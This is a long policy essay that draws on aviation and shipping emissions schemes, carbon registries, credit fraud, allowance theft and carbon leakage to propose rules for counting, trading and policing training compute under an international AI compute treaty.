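In 2016, ICAO agreed on CORSIA, a scheme in which airlines buy credits for emissions cuts elsewhere to offset growth in their sector's emissions. The baseline for measuring that growth is now 85% of 2019 emissions. Suppose the airlines on the covered routes emitted 100 million tonnes in 2019 and emit the same amount today. They are 15 million tonnes above the baseline, so each airline must buy credits for 15% of its own emissions on those routes, even if those emissions haven't grown.

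CORSIA tracks emissions from international flights without assigning them to countries. It covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part, and each airline reports to a single government, which passes the figures to ICAO. A compute treaty could copy that reporting arrangement, so that a developer with sites in ten countries would report to only one government.

CORSIA has done little so far to limit emissions. For 2021 to 2023, the baseline was the full 2019 level. Emissions stayed below it because of the pandemic, so airlines owed nothing. Their first obligations are for 2024, and they have until January 2028, thirty years after Kyoto, to hand in the credits.

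The IMO has had efficiency rules for new ships since 2013, but it still doesn't charge for emissions. Its Net-Zero Framework, which governments approved in April 2025, would have done so without assigning any emissions to countries. The framework set limits for 2028 to 2035 on the emissions per unit of energy a ship uses. A ship under any flag that exceeded these limits would at first have paid $100 or $380 a tonne, depending on how far it exceeded them. Much of the money would have helped developing countries clean up their shipping.

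Governments were due to adopt the framework that October, but a group led by the US and Saudi Arabia won a year's postponement. The governments met again in London in the first week of December 2026 and didn't vote. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that they approved the outline of a weaker package instead. It would start with one set of limits rather than two tiers, and the limits themselves would be set later. Companies that missed them could invest in clean shipping projects and earn a return, rather than pay into a fund.

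World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the delay and notes that most governments backed the framework's core design. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote could complicate later work on guidelines and verification, according to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. His concern is reasonable, since the IMO relies on its members to enforce its rules. But Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations also dispute the IMO's power to demand payments, arguing that compulsory contributions fall outside its treaty on air pollution. A compute treaty that hands difficult cases to another body should state that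 body's powers from the start.

Under the new outline, ships would have to comply from 2030 instead of 2028. At the 2024 rate, they will emit about 1.4 billion tonnes in those two years without a global charge. The framework would have charged for only part of that and prevented an even smaller part. The delay may do more harm in the longer term, because shipowners are ordering vessels that will sail for decades, and they don't know what the rules will be. The next talks are in April 2027, and the new text may not win a majority either.

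### How the EU counts half a voyage

Without waiting for the IMO, the EU extended its emissions trading system (ETS) to large ships in 2024, whatever their flag. The ETS counts all the emissions from a voyage between two EU ports and half of those from a voyage between an EU port and one elsewhere. If a ship emits 1,000 tonnes on its way from Rotterdam to New York, the ETS counts 500. Companies must surrender allowances for 70% of the emissions counted for 2025, or 350 tonnes in this case, and for all 500 from 2026 onward.

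The rule leaves the other half for the country at the far end. If the US adopted the same rule, the two halves would add up to 1,000 tonnes with no double counting, even without a treaty. Until then, half the voyage's emissions go uncounted. Shipping companies could also shrink the EU's half by adding a stop just outside the EU, so that only the short last leg counted. The EU therefore ignores container ships' stops at certain nearby transfer ports, including Tanger Med in Morocco.

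Shipping emissions under the EU ETS fell by about 3% in 2025, according to Biofuels Digest's *EU shipping emissions fell 3% in 2025* (2026). A change that small in one year could have many causes. The ETS has more clearly succeeded in making companies pay for part of their emissions from international voyages, which no global rule has done.

The EU was more ambitious with aircraft but had to scale back. In 2012, it began counting whole flights to and from its airports, including those of foreign airlines. The EU's top court had ruled this lawful, but the US, China, India and others objected to paying for emissions outside EU airspace. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from most other countries, originally for a year, to give ICAO time to agree on a global scheme. It later extended the exemption to the end of 2026. Flights leaving the EU emitted 154 million tonnes of carbon dioxide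 in 2025, according to Transport & Environment's *State of European Transport 2026* (2026), and airlines owed no EU allowances for most of the long-haul ones.

Governments can also include emissions from international aviation and shipping in their domestic targets. The UK plans to add its share to its carbon budgets from 2033, according to BusinessGreen's *'Irresponsible growth': Emissions from European flights rose above pre-pandemic levels in 2025*.

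### Training runs that cross borders

Data centres can share a training run without a very fast connection. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites periodically combine their changes. In November 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1 this way, with chips from 30 providers on three continents. The sites exchanged results only once every hundred steps. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of a unit in the running example, but enough to need advance approval under MIRI's draft treaty.

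Companies are linking far larger sites too. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same training runs. Both are in the US, but a similar link could cross a border.

Suppose developer D trains a model with 1 unit of compute, 60% of it in X and 40% in Y. The rules for ships and aircraft would divide the run like this:

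| Rule | X | Y | Uncounted if only X applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel sale: count compute where the chips supply it | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Carrier nationality: count it in D's home country | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half a voyage: divide it equally between the two countries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first rule works only if the place of sale is where the chips run. If it were the seller's address on the invoice, cloud company C could bill D from its headquarters in X, and X would count the whole run. Another cloud company could bill from a country with no cap.

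The half-and-half rule is the easiest to abuse. If D ran 99% of the training in X and 1% in Y, X would still count only half of the run. D could remove almost half a unit from X's account by renting a few chips abroad. The rule would also need a new formula for three countries, since three halves would add up to one and a half runs. Equal shares make sense for a voyage, because there is no better reason to assign a ship's mid-ocean emissions to one port than to the other, but data-centre logs make such a rough division unnecessary for compute.

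Of the three rules, only carrier nationality counts the whole run when Y has no cap. It is also consistent with basing national limits mainly on headquarters. The split between X and Y would then matter mainly for inspections.

Some runs may have no clear home company. In 2025, Nous Research, a US start-up, began training a model over a network that it coordinates through a blockchain, with the aim of letting outsiders contribute chips. Nous chose the run and can answer for it. If volunteers organised a run themselves, the ledger would have to allocate the compute by each chip's location instead.

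### Data centres in orbit, at sea and under foreign law

Computing in orbit has so far been tiny compared with the plans for it. In May 2025, a Chinese company launched 12 satellites with a combined speed of about 5 quadrillion operations a second, roughly that of two or three H100s. That November, the US start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 and used it to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

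Space law already offers a default country for compute in orbit, because under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. Only a country that launches the satellite, arranges the launch or provides the launch site can register it. Registration is still a weak basis for a cap, as shipping shows. UNFCCC noted in 1996 that countries that register ships often have little direct responsibility for how the ships operate. A developer's home country should therefore count training that the developer runs in orbit, and the registering country should count it only if no home country does.

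Inspectors can't visit a satellite, so they would have to record its chips before launch. After launch, they could use the size of its solar panels to estimate the most computing it could do. Panels that produce 100 kilowatts could power at most about 140 H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each. The actual number would be lower because cooling and other equipment also use power.

Most data centres at sea have been close to shore. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and in 2023 the Chinese company Highlander submerged a commercial module off Hainan. A territorial rule assigns such sites to the coastal state. If a company put chips on a ship on the high seas, the country whose flag the ship flew would have jurisdiction, which has the same weakness as it does for satellites.

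A data embassy is on land in the host country's territory, but the host gives up some authority over it. Estonia set up the first under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of important government databases. Luxembourg's officials can't enter Estonia's part of the building without permission. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in 2025 would go further by letting foreign governments and companies run data centres there under foreign law.

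Estonia's backups don't matter for a training cap, but a large AI site with the same protection would. If the site that D rents in Y became a data embassy of X, a territorial rule would still make Y responsible for 6 units that its officials couldn't inspect. The country that gains authority over the site should have to inspect it and report its compute. Y could still check chip imports and the electricity supply, since both pass through its territory.

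### Whether to name an owner before the cap starts

A residual account is a separate line for activity that has no agreed owner, like the one for bunker fuels. It keeps the world total complete only if countries fill it in, and a government has little reason to improve a figure that doesn't count against its limit. Early bunker data were poor. Only seven industrialised countries gave separate figures for aviation in their first reports, and estimates of the fuel ships used in 1990 ranged from 100 to 150 million tonnes.

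Leaving out bunker fuels probably helped governments agree on Kyoto, and those fuels produced only about 3% of the world's carbon dioxide. A 3% gap in a compute cap would be much more serious, because a developer could use it for the run that the cap was meant to prevent. For the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, 3% of a year's computing at rated speed is about 33 units, more than five times D's largest run.

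A compute treaty should set a default rule for assigning compute to countries before the cap starts. Most cases would be settled by assigning a training run to the country where the company behind it has its headquarters, with the country where the chips are located as the fallback. The fallback would also apply if nobody could identify the company. For chips on the high seas, it would mean the ship's flag country, and for chips in orbit, the country that registered the spacecraft. Governments could still dispute a case, but the compute would count against the default country's limit until they agreed on another.

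The treaty would still need a residual account for compute that inspectors discover but can't yet attribute to a country. This compute could count against each government's limit in proportion to its own total, like the last option in the 1996 table. Suppose the national accounts add up to 100 units and the residual account holds 3. Each government would add 3% to its own figure, so X would count 13.39 units instead of 13. This is unfair to governments that had nothing to do with the training, but it would give them a reason to help find the owner, because they would stop counting the extra units once the owner was known.

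Countries should also find it easier to agree on a rule now than after the industry has grown without one. By 1996, the Netherlands already sold so much fuel to foreign ships that counting emissions where the fuel was sold would have added a fifth to its total. No country yet has that much at stake in orbital computing.

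## Recording transfers so that nothing is counted twice

A country that uses less than its limit may want to sell what is left. Suppose a treaty counts training where the chips are, and allows 4 units a year in X and 10 in Y. Sites in X perform 2 units and sites in Y perform 11, so Y is 1 unit over its limit. X sells Y one of its spare units:

| | X | Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 11 | 13 |
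| Limit before the sale | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Limit after the sale | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Limit after the sale if X does not subtract the unit | 4 | 11 | 15 |

With limits of 3 and 11, both countries comply. If X doesn't subtract the unit it sold, total permitted training rises from 14 units to 15, and X can use a unit that Y has already used. The error is easy to miss because the two countries have used only 13 units so far.

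### Three kinds of double counting

Emissions markets trade credits as well as allowances. A credit rewards someone for emitting less than an estimate of what they would otherwise have emitted. *Addressing the risk of double counting emission reductions under the UNFCCC* (Schneider, Kollmuss and Lazarus, 2014) describes several ways one reduction can be counted twice.

Double issuance means issuing two units for the same tonne. It can easily happen when several companies contribute to one reduction. For example, the maker of a biofuel and the haulage firm that burns it can both say they replaced diesel. Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which gave credits to projects in developing countries, made the fuel's user the default claimant. A producer could claim the credits only if it tracked the fuel until someone burned it and made sure, for example by contract, that the user wouldn't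 claim them too.

Double use means using the same unit twice. Under the Kyoto Protocol, every unit had a serial number, countries held their units in electronic registries, and a central log checked each transfer against the rules. A registry also has to permanently remove a unit from circulation once someone has used it.

Double claiming means that two countries count the same reduction, as X and Y would if X kept its limit of 4. Kyoto prevented this for projects in countries with limits of their own by requiring the host country to convert one of its national units into each credit, instead of creating a new one. If a country with a budget of 460 million tonnes sold credits for a cut of 1 million, its emissions and its budget both fell by 1 million, so only the buyer gained room to emit.

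Trade between companies in different countries can also make national accounts inaccurate. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 920/2010*, national registries had to hold one Kyoto unit in reserve for every EU allowance they had issued. If a Spanish power company sold 1,000 allowances to a Polish one, a clearing process could later move 1,000 Kyoto units from Spain to Poland. A compute treaty would need a similar link, so that a sale between companies in different countries also changed those countries' limits.

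### Corresponding adjustments under the Paris Agreement

Developing countries had no limits under Kyoto, so they didn't have to subtract anything when they sold credits. Now nearly every country has a target, so double claiming is a risk in almost every sale. Schneider and colleagues cite estimates that it could reach from 0.4 billion to more than 1 billion tonnes by 2020, and note that Brazil had said it wouldn't adjust its accounts for what it sold. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, warned that double claiming could eliminate the entire climate benefit of the Paris pledges.

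In 2021, governments agreed on a remedy for double counting under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement. A country that sells an emissions reduction makes a corresponding adjustment by adding the amount sold to its reported emissions, and the buyer subtracts the same amount. If the seller emits 99 million tonnes after selling a cut of 1 million, it reports 100 million. A buyer that emits 51 million reports 50 million, so the reported total equals the 150 million tonnes the two countries emitted.

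The seller's government first authorises the units for use abroad. It can also choose what triggers its adjustment. ERS's *Avoiding Double Claiming*, the rules of a private crediting standard, lists three options: authorisation, issuance or use of the credit. Buyers such as Switzerland, Japan and Singapore sign a separate agreement with each selling country. The first transfer, in January 2024, gave Switzerland 1,916 tonnes of reductions from electric buses in Bangkok. Through 2025, countries completed few transfers compared with the number of agreements. Credits that airlines use under CORSIA also need an adjustment.

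Kyoto's central log could stop an invalid transfer, but under Article 6 the UN's climate secretariat mostly looks for inconsistencies in what countries report afterwards. The adjustments appear in biennial transparency reports, which some governments file late or not at all. A buyer could therefore use a unit long before anyone can confirm that the seller has adjusted its account. In a compute registry, the same transaction should lower the seller's limit and raise the buyer's, so that neither government has to make a separate adjustment.

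### How Hungary sold used credits

The EU ETS used to let plants cover some of their emissions with CDM credits instead of allowances. A Hungarian plant surrendered its credits to the government to settle what it owed under the EU ETS. The government could then use the credits towards Hungary's Kyoto limit by retiring them, which was a separate step. A surrendered credit was still valid under Kyoto until a government retired it.

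Hungary also had a large surplus of national units, which were worth less than credits. In March 2010, its government sold used credits and said it would retire the same number of national units in their place. Isramart (2010), a site that reposts carbon-market news, described this as a legal use of a loophole. Kyoto's accounts still balanced, because Hungary would retire one unit for each tonne that its plants had emitted. However, the credits could not be used again in the EU ETS, and *The recycled CER cabaret* (2010), by the Hungarian research centre REKK, explains that the terms of sale barred them from returning to the EU.

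Some used credits returned to the market anyway. According to Corporate Watch, a campaign group, the government sold two million credits to a firm called Hungarian Energy Power, which sold them to Microdyne, a British trading house. A source at Microdyne confirmed that the firm knew plants had already surrendered the credits. Soon afterwards, 7,000 used credits were traded on the Paris exchange BlueNext, which suspended immediate-delivery trading in CDM credits. A credit's serial number identified the project behind it but didn't by itself show whether a plant had already used the credit.

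Plants couldn't validly surrender the credits a second time, so the episode harmed buyers and confidence in the market more than it harmed the cap. The European Commission quickly changed its registry rules. The amendment, approved on 16 April according to I4CE's *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS*, stopped surrendered credits from re-entering the EU market. That still left about 100 million used credits that governments might sell elsewhere, according to Isramart's *Sale of used carbon offsets unlikely to hit prices* (2010).

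A compute registry should close this gap from the start. When developer D surrenders an allowance for a training run, the registry should cancel it for D and for D's government in one step. Otherwise the government could resell an allowance that had already covered a run.

### Stolen allowances

The registries also had a simpler weakness, because anyone with an account's login details could move its allowances. On 28 January 2010, criminals sent registry users fake emails directing them to a website that asked for their user codes and passwords. The research institute IISD (2010) reported that some fraudulent transfers followed.

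That November, the cement company Holcim lost 1.6 million allowances from its Romanian account. One million went to an account in Italy and 600,000 to one in Liechtenstein. Holcim asked the European Commission to block the allowances, but the Commission replied that it had no power to do so and that the details of the transactions were confidential for five years. The allowances remained valid, so a plant could still surrender them. *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 7 April 2016* (2016), from the EU's top court, the CJEU, reports that a lower court had dismissed Holcim's claim for compensation. Holcim valued the allowances it had not recovered at about €15 million.

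In January 2011, thieves took another 1.3 million allowances from the Czech registry while its operator's building was evacuated because of a bomb scare. The law firm HFW put the total stolen at 3.1 million units, worth about €45 million. Sources told Ecosystem Marketplace that the thieves sold what they took within minutes (*EU Says Emissions Allowance Theft Near $40 Million*, 2011). On 19 January the Commission suspended transactions in every national registry, except for allocating and surrendering allowances (IISD, 2011). Each registry had to meet minimum security requirements before reopening.

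The Commission had already begun to tighten the rules. Its October 2010 regulation required countries to use a single EU registry for allowances from 2012, called for stricter identity checks and let authorities refuse suspicious applicants. By 2013, the rules also required a second person to approve many transfers and delayed them by about a day. A buyer who acted in good faith could keep stolen allowances, which protected the market but left the victim with the loss.

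Automated checks of the totals couldn't have exposed these thefts, because no new allowances came into existence. A compute registry would need similar security, but it would have the advantage that large training runs take weeks. The regulator could delay transfers for several days without much disruption, and could stop a run if the developer turned out to be using stolen allowances. The EU registry also blocked transfers out of a plant's account if the plant's verified emissions for the past year were missing on 1 April. D likewise shouldn't be able to sell allowances before anyone knows how many it needs.

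### Two proposals for tradable compute permits

Several writers have proposed markets for compute. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes capping the compute available for high-stakes training runs and letting developers trade permits for it. Independent evaluations would help set a risk multiplier for each developer. A run of 6 units would require 3 permits at a multiplier of 0.5 and 9 at a multiplier of 1.5. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying, and permit auctions could pay for auditors in poorer countries.

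Christoph shows how a price could reward safety work, but not how anyone would set the multipliers accurately. Evaluators can't test a model before it exists, so the multiplier for a new run would have to be provisional. The multipliers also let the same number of permits cover different amounts of compute. Suppose the cloud company C has a multiplier of 1.5 and sells 3 permits to D, which has a multiplier of 0.5. C gives up 2 units of training and D gains 6, so total training rises by 4 units with no change in the number of permits. That is reasonable only if D's training is a third as risky per unit as C's. A ledger would need to record both the physical compute and the weighted figure. Christoph would cap the compute itself, but doesn't explain how that cap would hold if trades like this one can raise the total.

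Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a market for inference instead. They want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and they think a cap on training would harm research. Each large company would receive free allowances for electrical power every year:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP that the company performs, and the benchmark is the power that each FLOP should use. The assistance factor lets the government give more allowances to companies that use clean electricity, for example, or fewer to those that broke the rules. Suppose two companies have the same output and each receive 10 allowances. The more efficient one needs only 8 and can sell 2 to the other, which needs 12. Companies could also save spare allowances for later years.

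The paper proves that a company would use less compute under this system. In its model, compute has diminishing returns and each FLOP costs a fixed amount *a*. Without trading, the company's best amount of compute is (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), where *k* describes how quickly results improve. If allowances cost *b* per FLOP, *a + b* replaces *a* in the formula. This applies even to a company with spare allowances, because using one means giving up the money from selling it. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, the company uses half as much compute as it would without trading.

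The mathematics is right, but a tax of *b* would have the same effect. The proof takes the price as given rather than deriving it from the size of the cap. It also treats each company's allocation as fixed, but under the formula a company earns more allowances by performing more FLOP. If every company doubled its output, the number of allowances would double too, unless the government tightened the benchmark. This makes the proposal closer to an efficiency standard than to a fixed cap.

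Its benchmark is in watts per FLOP, but watts measure a rate of energy use, so an annual account would need joules per FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi also don't explain how a regulator would tell inference from training. A company short of inference allowances could relabel customer work as training, while Christoph's system would tempt companies to relabel training as inference. If both systems used the same ledger, with one label for each job, a job relabelled to escape one cap would count against the other.

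### One job, two entries

A cloud company and its customer both have records of the same job, much as the maker and the user of a biofuel both have a claim to the same emissions reduction. For each job, C could subtract the compute it rents out and D could add it, as in double-entry bookkeeping. Before a job started, the registry would issue an identifier for it, linked to the run number if the job was part of a training run. C would enter the job as compute supplied to D, and D as compute received from C. Both entries would give the site, chip type, chip-hours, FLOP and purpose.

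D has 6 units of training at the site it rents from C. Suppose D under-reports part of it:

| Job at the rented site | C's entry | D's entry | Amount the ledger counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of D's largest run | −4.5 | +4.5 | 4.5 |
| D's other runs | −1.5 | +1.2 | 1.5 |
| Total | −6.0 | +5.7 | 6.0 |

The ledger would use the higher figure until the companies explained the difference. D would owe allowances for all 6 units because it directs the work. If D entered nothing, C would owe them instead, which would give C a good reason to refuse jobs without an identifier. A reseller between C and D would add and subtract the same amount under the same identifier, so its total wouldn't change.

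When D surrendered its allowances, the registry would link their serial numbers to the job and cancel them, so that nobody could use them for another job or charge D twice for this one. The system would catch honest mistakes and cheating by either C or D alone, but not an agreement between them to leave out a job. To detect that omission, a regulator would have to compare all the jobs recorded at the site with what its chips could have performed.

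### When it matters who holds the compute

Accurate records can't make every trade safe. In *Regulatory Trading*, Weisbach explains that carbon dioxide suits trading unusually well because it mixes evenly in the air, regulators can measure it, the cost of cutting it varies widely, there are many buyers and sellers, and few people object to a market in it. For other pollutants, trading can create "hot spots", where the total stays the same but the harm grows. Suppose each of two plants can safely emit 50 units of a toxic chemical. If one buys permits for 25 units from the other, they still emit 100 units together, but the people near the buyer now live with 75. After a 2005 US rule let power plants trade mercury emissions, medical groups sued over this danger, and a court struck the rule down in 2008.

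Training compute has the same problem. If D has a limit of 7 units and C has a limit of 5, D could buy all of C's allowances and use 12 units to train a single model. The total would be unchanged, but the model could be far more capable than either company could have trained before. A market makes this more likely, because the developer planning the largest run may well offer the highest price. Saving allowances would have a similar effect, since D could use several years' worth on one run.

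Weisbach discusses several remedies for hot spots, including separate trading zones and exchange rates between polluters. Christoph's multipliers are a kind of exchange rate. For training, the most important safeguard would be a fixed limit on each run, however many allowances the developer holds. The regulator should also approve each buyer, and refuse developers that have poor security or answer to no government in the treaty. Few companies train the largest models, so one of them could buy up allowances to keep them from its rivals. A limit on how many each group may hold would reduce that risk.

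Small runs are harder to regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research finding that models well below regulators' compute thresholds can still be dangerous, and that lowering the thresholds enough to catch them would disrupt a lot of harmless work. A permit market can't solve this, because a dangerous small run might need hardly any permits. Regulators would have to test what the models can do.

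Trading suits Bornstein and Bedi's purpose better. If the aim is to save electricity, it matters much less which company uses a megawatt-hour. Companies could therefore trade inference allowances fairly freely, even if the regulator had to approve every sale of training allowances.

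## Detecting and limiting leakage to places and activities outside the cap

A registry can be free of errors and theft while the activity it limits carries on somewhere else. If a carbon price makes a Spanish cement works cut its output, and a Moroccan one produces more to serve the same customers, the EU's accounts show a reduction, but the world's emissions may hardly change. This is leakage, and economists express it as a rate:

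leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the cap ÷ fall in emissions inside it

Suppose a cap cuts emissions by 10 million tonnes inside its borders and causes a rise of 2 million tonnes outside. The leakage rate is 20%, and world emissions fall by 8 million tonnes. A rate above 100% would mean the cap increased world emissions, which could happen if production moved to much dirtier factories abroad.

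Both changes are measured against what would have happened without the cap. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have to estimate leakage even when the accounts are perfect.

### How emissions leak

Production moves first, because a foreign factory with spare capacity can take customers from a European one within months. Investment moves more slowly. A company may keep its old European plant running but build the next one abroad, where it will operate for decades.

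Emissions can also leak without any company moving. If Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices for these fuels fall and other countries burn more. Cleaner technology has the opposite effect, since a company that develops a better process to avoid the carbon price may use it in all its factories. Leakage can then be negative, meaning that emissions outside the cap fall too.

### Forecasts and observations

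Most forecasts of leakage come from economic models that simulate how trade and production respond to a carbon price. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 of these studies. Leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. The mean was 6% in scenarios where the capped countries also charged imports for their emissions. Part of that drop came from other differences between the scenarios; with those held constant, the import charge lowered leakage by 6 percentage points.

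A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found leakage forecasts from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Some models covered only one sector, such as electricity in parts of the US, where a utility can easily buy power from the next state. Forecasts were lower for caps that covered more of the world's emissions.

Studies of actual outcomes under the EU ETS have mostly found much less leakage. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,122 multinationals between 2007 and 2014, 261 of which had plants in the EU ETS. Because these 261 companies already had sites abroad, they could move production more easily than most. If they had done so, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen faster than it did at the other multinationals. The researchers found no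 sign of this and ruled out a leakage rate above 14%. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) looked for leakage in trade, using both the value of goods and the carbon emitted in making them, and found none.

Investment is the exception. Studies of German and Italian companies found that the EU ETS led some of them to invest or produce more abroad, and Chen and colleagues' pooled results also show a significant effect. The effect in Germany came mostly from companies that can move more easily because they have little heavy equipment.

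The forecasts and observations conflict less than they seem to. A ceiling of 14% is at least as high as the average forecast in Branger and Quirion's review. The study of multinationals also couldn't detect sales lost to foreign rivals, and neither it nor the trade studies could measure the effect of lower world fuel prices, an effect that many models include.

Free allowances probably explain part of the remaining gap, but how much is unknown. Most of the studies cover years when vulnerable industries received generous free allocations, and for much of that time allowances were also cheap. The European results are therefore weak evidence about a scheme with expensive allowances and no free ones. A low price doesn't guarantee that leakage won't happen, though. Chen and colleagues note that investment leaked from China's pilot schemes at an average price of only about $5 a tonne.

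### What free allowances cost

The EU gives a factory free allowances based on its output and a benchmark set by the cleanest plants in its industry. Sectors at high risk of leakage receive a larger share of the benchmark. Suppose a plant in one of these sectors makes a million tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, and emits 800,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At a benchmark of 0.7 tonnes per tonne of clinker, it receives 700,000 allowances and has to buy 100,000. If an allowance costs €80, the plant pays €8 million instead of €64 million.

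Linking the allowances to output discourages the company from moving. If it could keep all 700,000 allowances after closing the works, it could sell them for €56 million and import clinker instead.

The works still saves €80 for every tonne of emissions it avoids by making clinker more cleanly. But each extra tonne of clinker adds €8 to its carbon costs instead of €64, so the price of cement hardly reflects the pollution, and builders have little reason to use less of it. The government also gives up €56 million in auction revenue. Even so, the European Commission's July 2026 review proposed increasing free allocation, according to *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), a position paper for the campaign group Sandbag.

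This remedy would be useless for a training cap. Clinker is separate from the emissions that a carbon cap limits, but a training cap limits the output itself. If developer D received a free allowance for every unit of training it did, it would always have enough allowances, and the cap would not limit its training.

### The EU's charge on imports

The alternative is to charge importers for emissions too. Since January 2026, the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) has applied to imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will buy certificates to cover the emissions from making these goods. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027, according to *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026).

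The foreign factory first measures its total emissions, under rules close to those of the EU ETS, and divides them among its products. It adds the emissions from making any covered materials it bought, such as the iron in its steel. The result is the product's embedded emissions. McCloskey's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* (2025) gives the formula for the part that the importer has to cover:

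chargeable emissions = embedded emissions − free-allocation adjustment − carbon price already paid

The adjustment gives imports the same relief that EU factories get from free allowances, and it is due to shrink to zero by 2034 as those allowances disappear. Suppose an importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel with embedded emissions of 2 tonnes per tonne, the benchmark is 1.4, and the factory paid no carbon price at home:

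| | 2026 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded emissions (t) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Free-allocation adjustment (t) | 1,365 | 0 |
| Chargeable emissions (t) | 635 | 2,000 |
| Charge at €80 a tonne | €50,800 | €160,000 |

An importer without verified data can use a default emissions value for the product and its country of origin. Defaults include a mark-up, which rises from 10% to 30% for most goods, according to EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*. Without the mark-up, importers would use the default for every factory that emits more than its country's average. Suppose the average is 2 tonnes and one factory emits 2.6. With a 10% mark-up, the importer can declare 2.2 and avoid paying for 0.4 tonnes. A 30% mark-up raises the default to 2.6, which removes the advantage.

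Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), a Norwegian page that reproduces the reasoning behind these values, describes another safeguard. If a manufacturer can't identify where a material came from, it must use the figure for the country with the highest emissions, so that it can't avoid a high default by claiming not to know the origin.

### Sending the cleanest goods to Europe

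An exporter can also lower the charge without cutting emissions by sending its cleanest output to Europe and the rest elsewhere, which is called resource shuffling. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2547* (2025) prevents this within a single factory. If a factory makes the same product by a clean method and a dirty one, it has to declare the average emissions of the two. But a company with a clean factory and a dirty one can still choose which of them supplies Europe.

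China would have ample scope to send its cleanest products to the EU and the rest elsewhere. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, calculates that China's CBAM-covered exports of flat steel to the EU are only 0.8% of the country's production. Once the system is fully in force, charges on all of China's covered exports would come to €1,385 million a year at average emissions, but €303 million if China sent its cleanest products. China's exports would therefore incur 78% less in charges even if its factories didn't cut their emissions at all. This scenario is hypothetical, and demand for clean steel might encourage companies to build more clean plants. Still, regulators can't tell from importers' declarations alone whether emissions fell or only the products' destinations changed.

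Leakage can also move down the supply chain. If steel becomes more expensive in Europe but imported machinery is exempt from the charge, manufacturers have a reason to make their machines abroad. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to cover 417 more products from 2028, mostly simple goods with a lot of iron, steel or aluminium (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). Extending the charge further down the chain may bring little climate benefit. Carbon Market Watch's *Proposed CBAM reforms serving industrial lobbies need climate refocus* (2025) cites a Commission estimate that the original product list would cut emissions by 38.3 million tonnes by 2030, and that the extension proposed at the time would add only 0.6–2% to that reduction.

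### Counting emissions where people consume

A consumption-based account starts with a country's territorial emissions, adds those from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports. If a country emits 100 million tonnes at home, 20 million of them from making exports, and its imports caused 35 million tonnes abroad, its consumption-based total is 115 million tonnes.

Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide comes from making goods and services for people in other countries. Estimates for the early 2020s put the UK's consumption emissions around 40% above its territorial ones, and China's nearly 10% below.

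These gaps are not leakage rates, because Britain would import a lot of goods from China even without any climate policy. To measure leakage, researchers have to isolate the effect of the policy. One study that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite did this for the Kyoto Protocol and found that countries with targets imported about 8% more embodied carbon from countries without them. Consumption accounts are therefore useful as a warning of possible leakage, particularly if a country's territorial emissions fall while its consumption emissions don't.

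### How easily training can move

A trained model is much easier to export than cement. A model with a trillion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers, takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in under 15 minutes. Sending the 50 trillion tokens of text used to train it might take two days.

The chips are harder to move. D rents a site in Y that performs 6 units a year. That takes about 48,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, and the chips alone need 34 megawatts. Few places have that much capacity idle, and a new site needs buildings, a grid connection and chips that only a few companies make. Export controls can restrict where those chips go, but they do little if a developer can rent the same chips over the internet.

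Training is likely to move outside the cap slowly at first, then faster as companies build new data centres there. Carbon leakage has been clearer in investment than in trade, which suggests monitoring construction and chip orders as well as existing sites.

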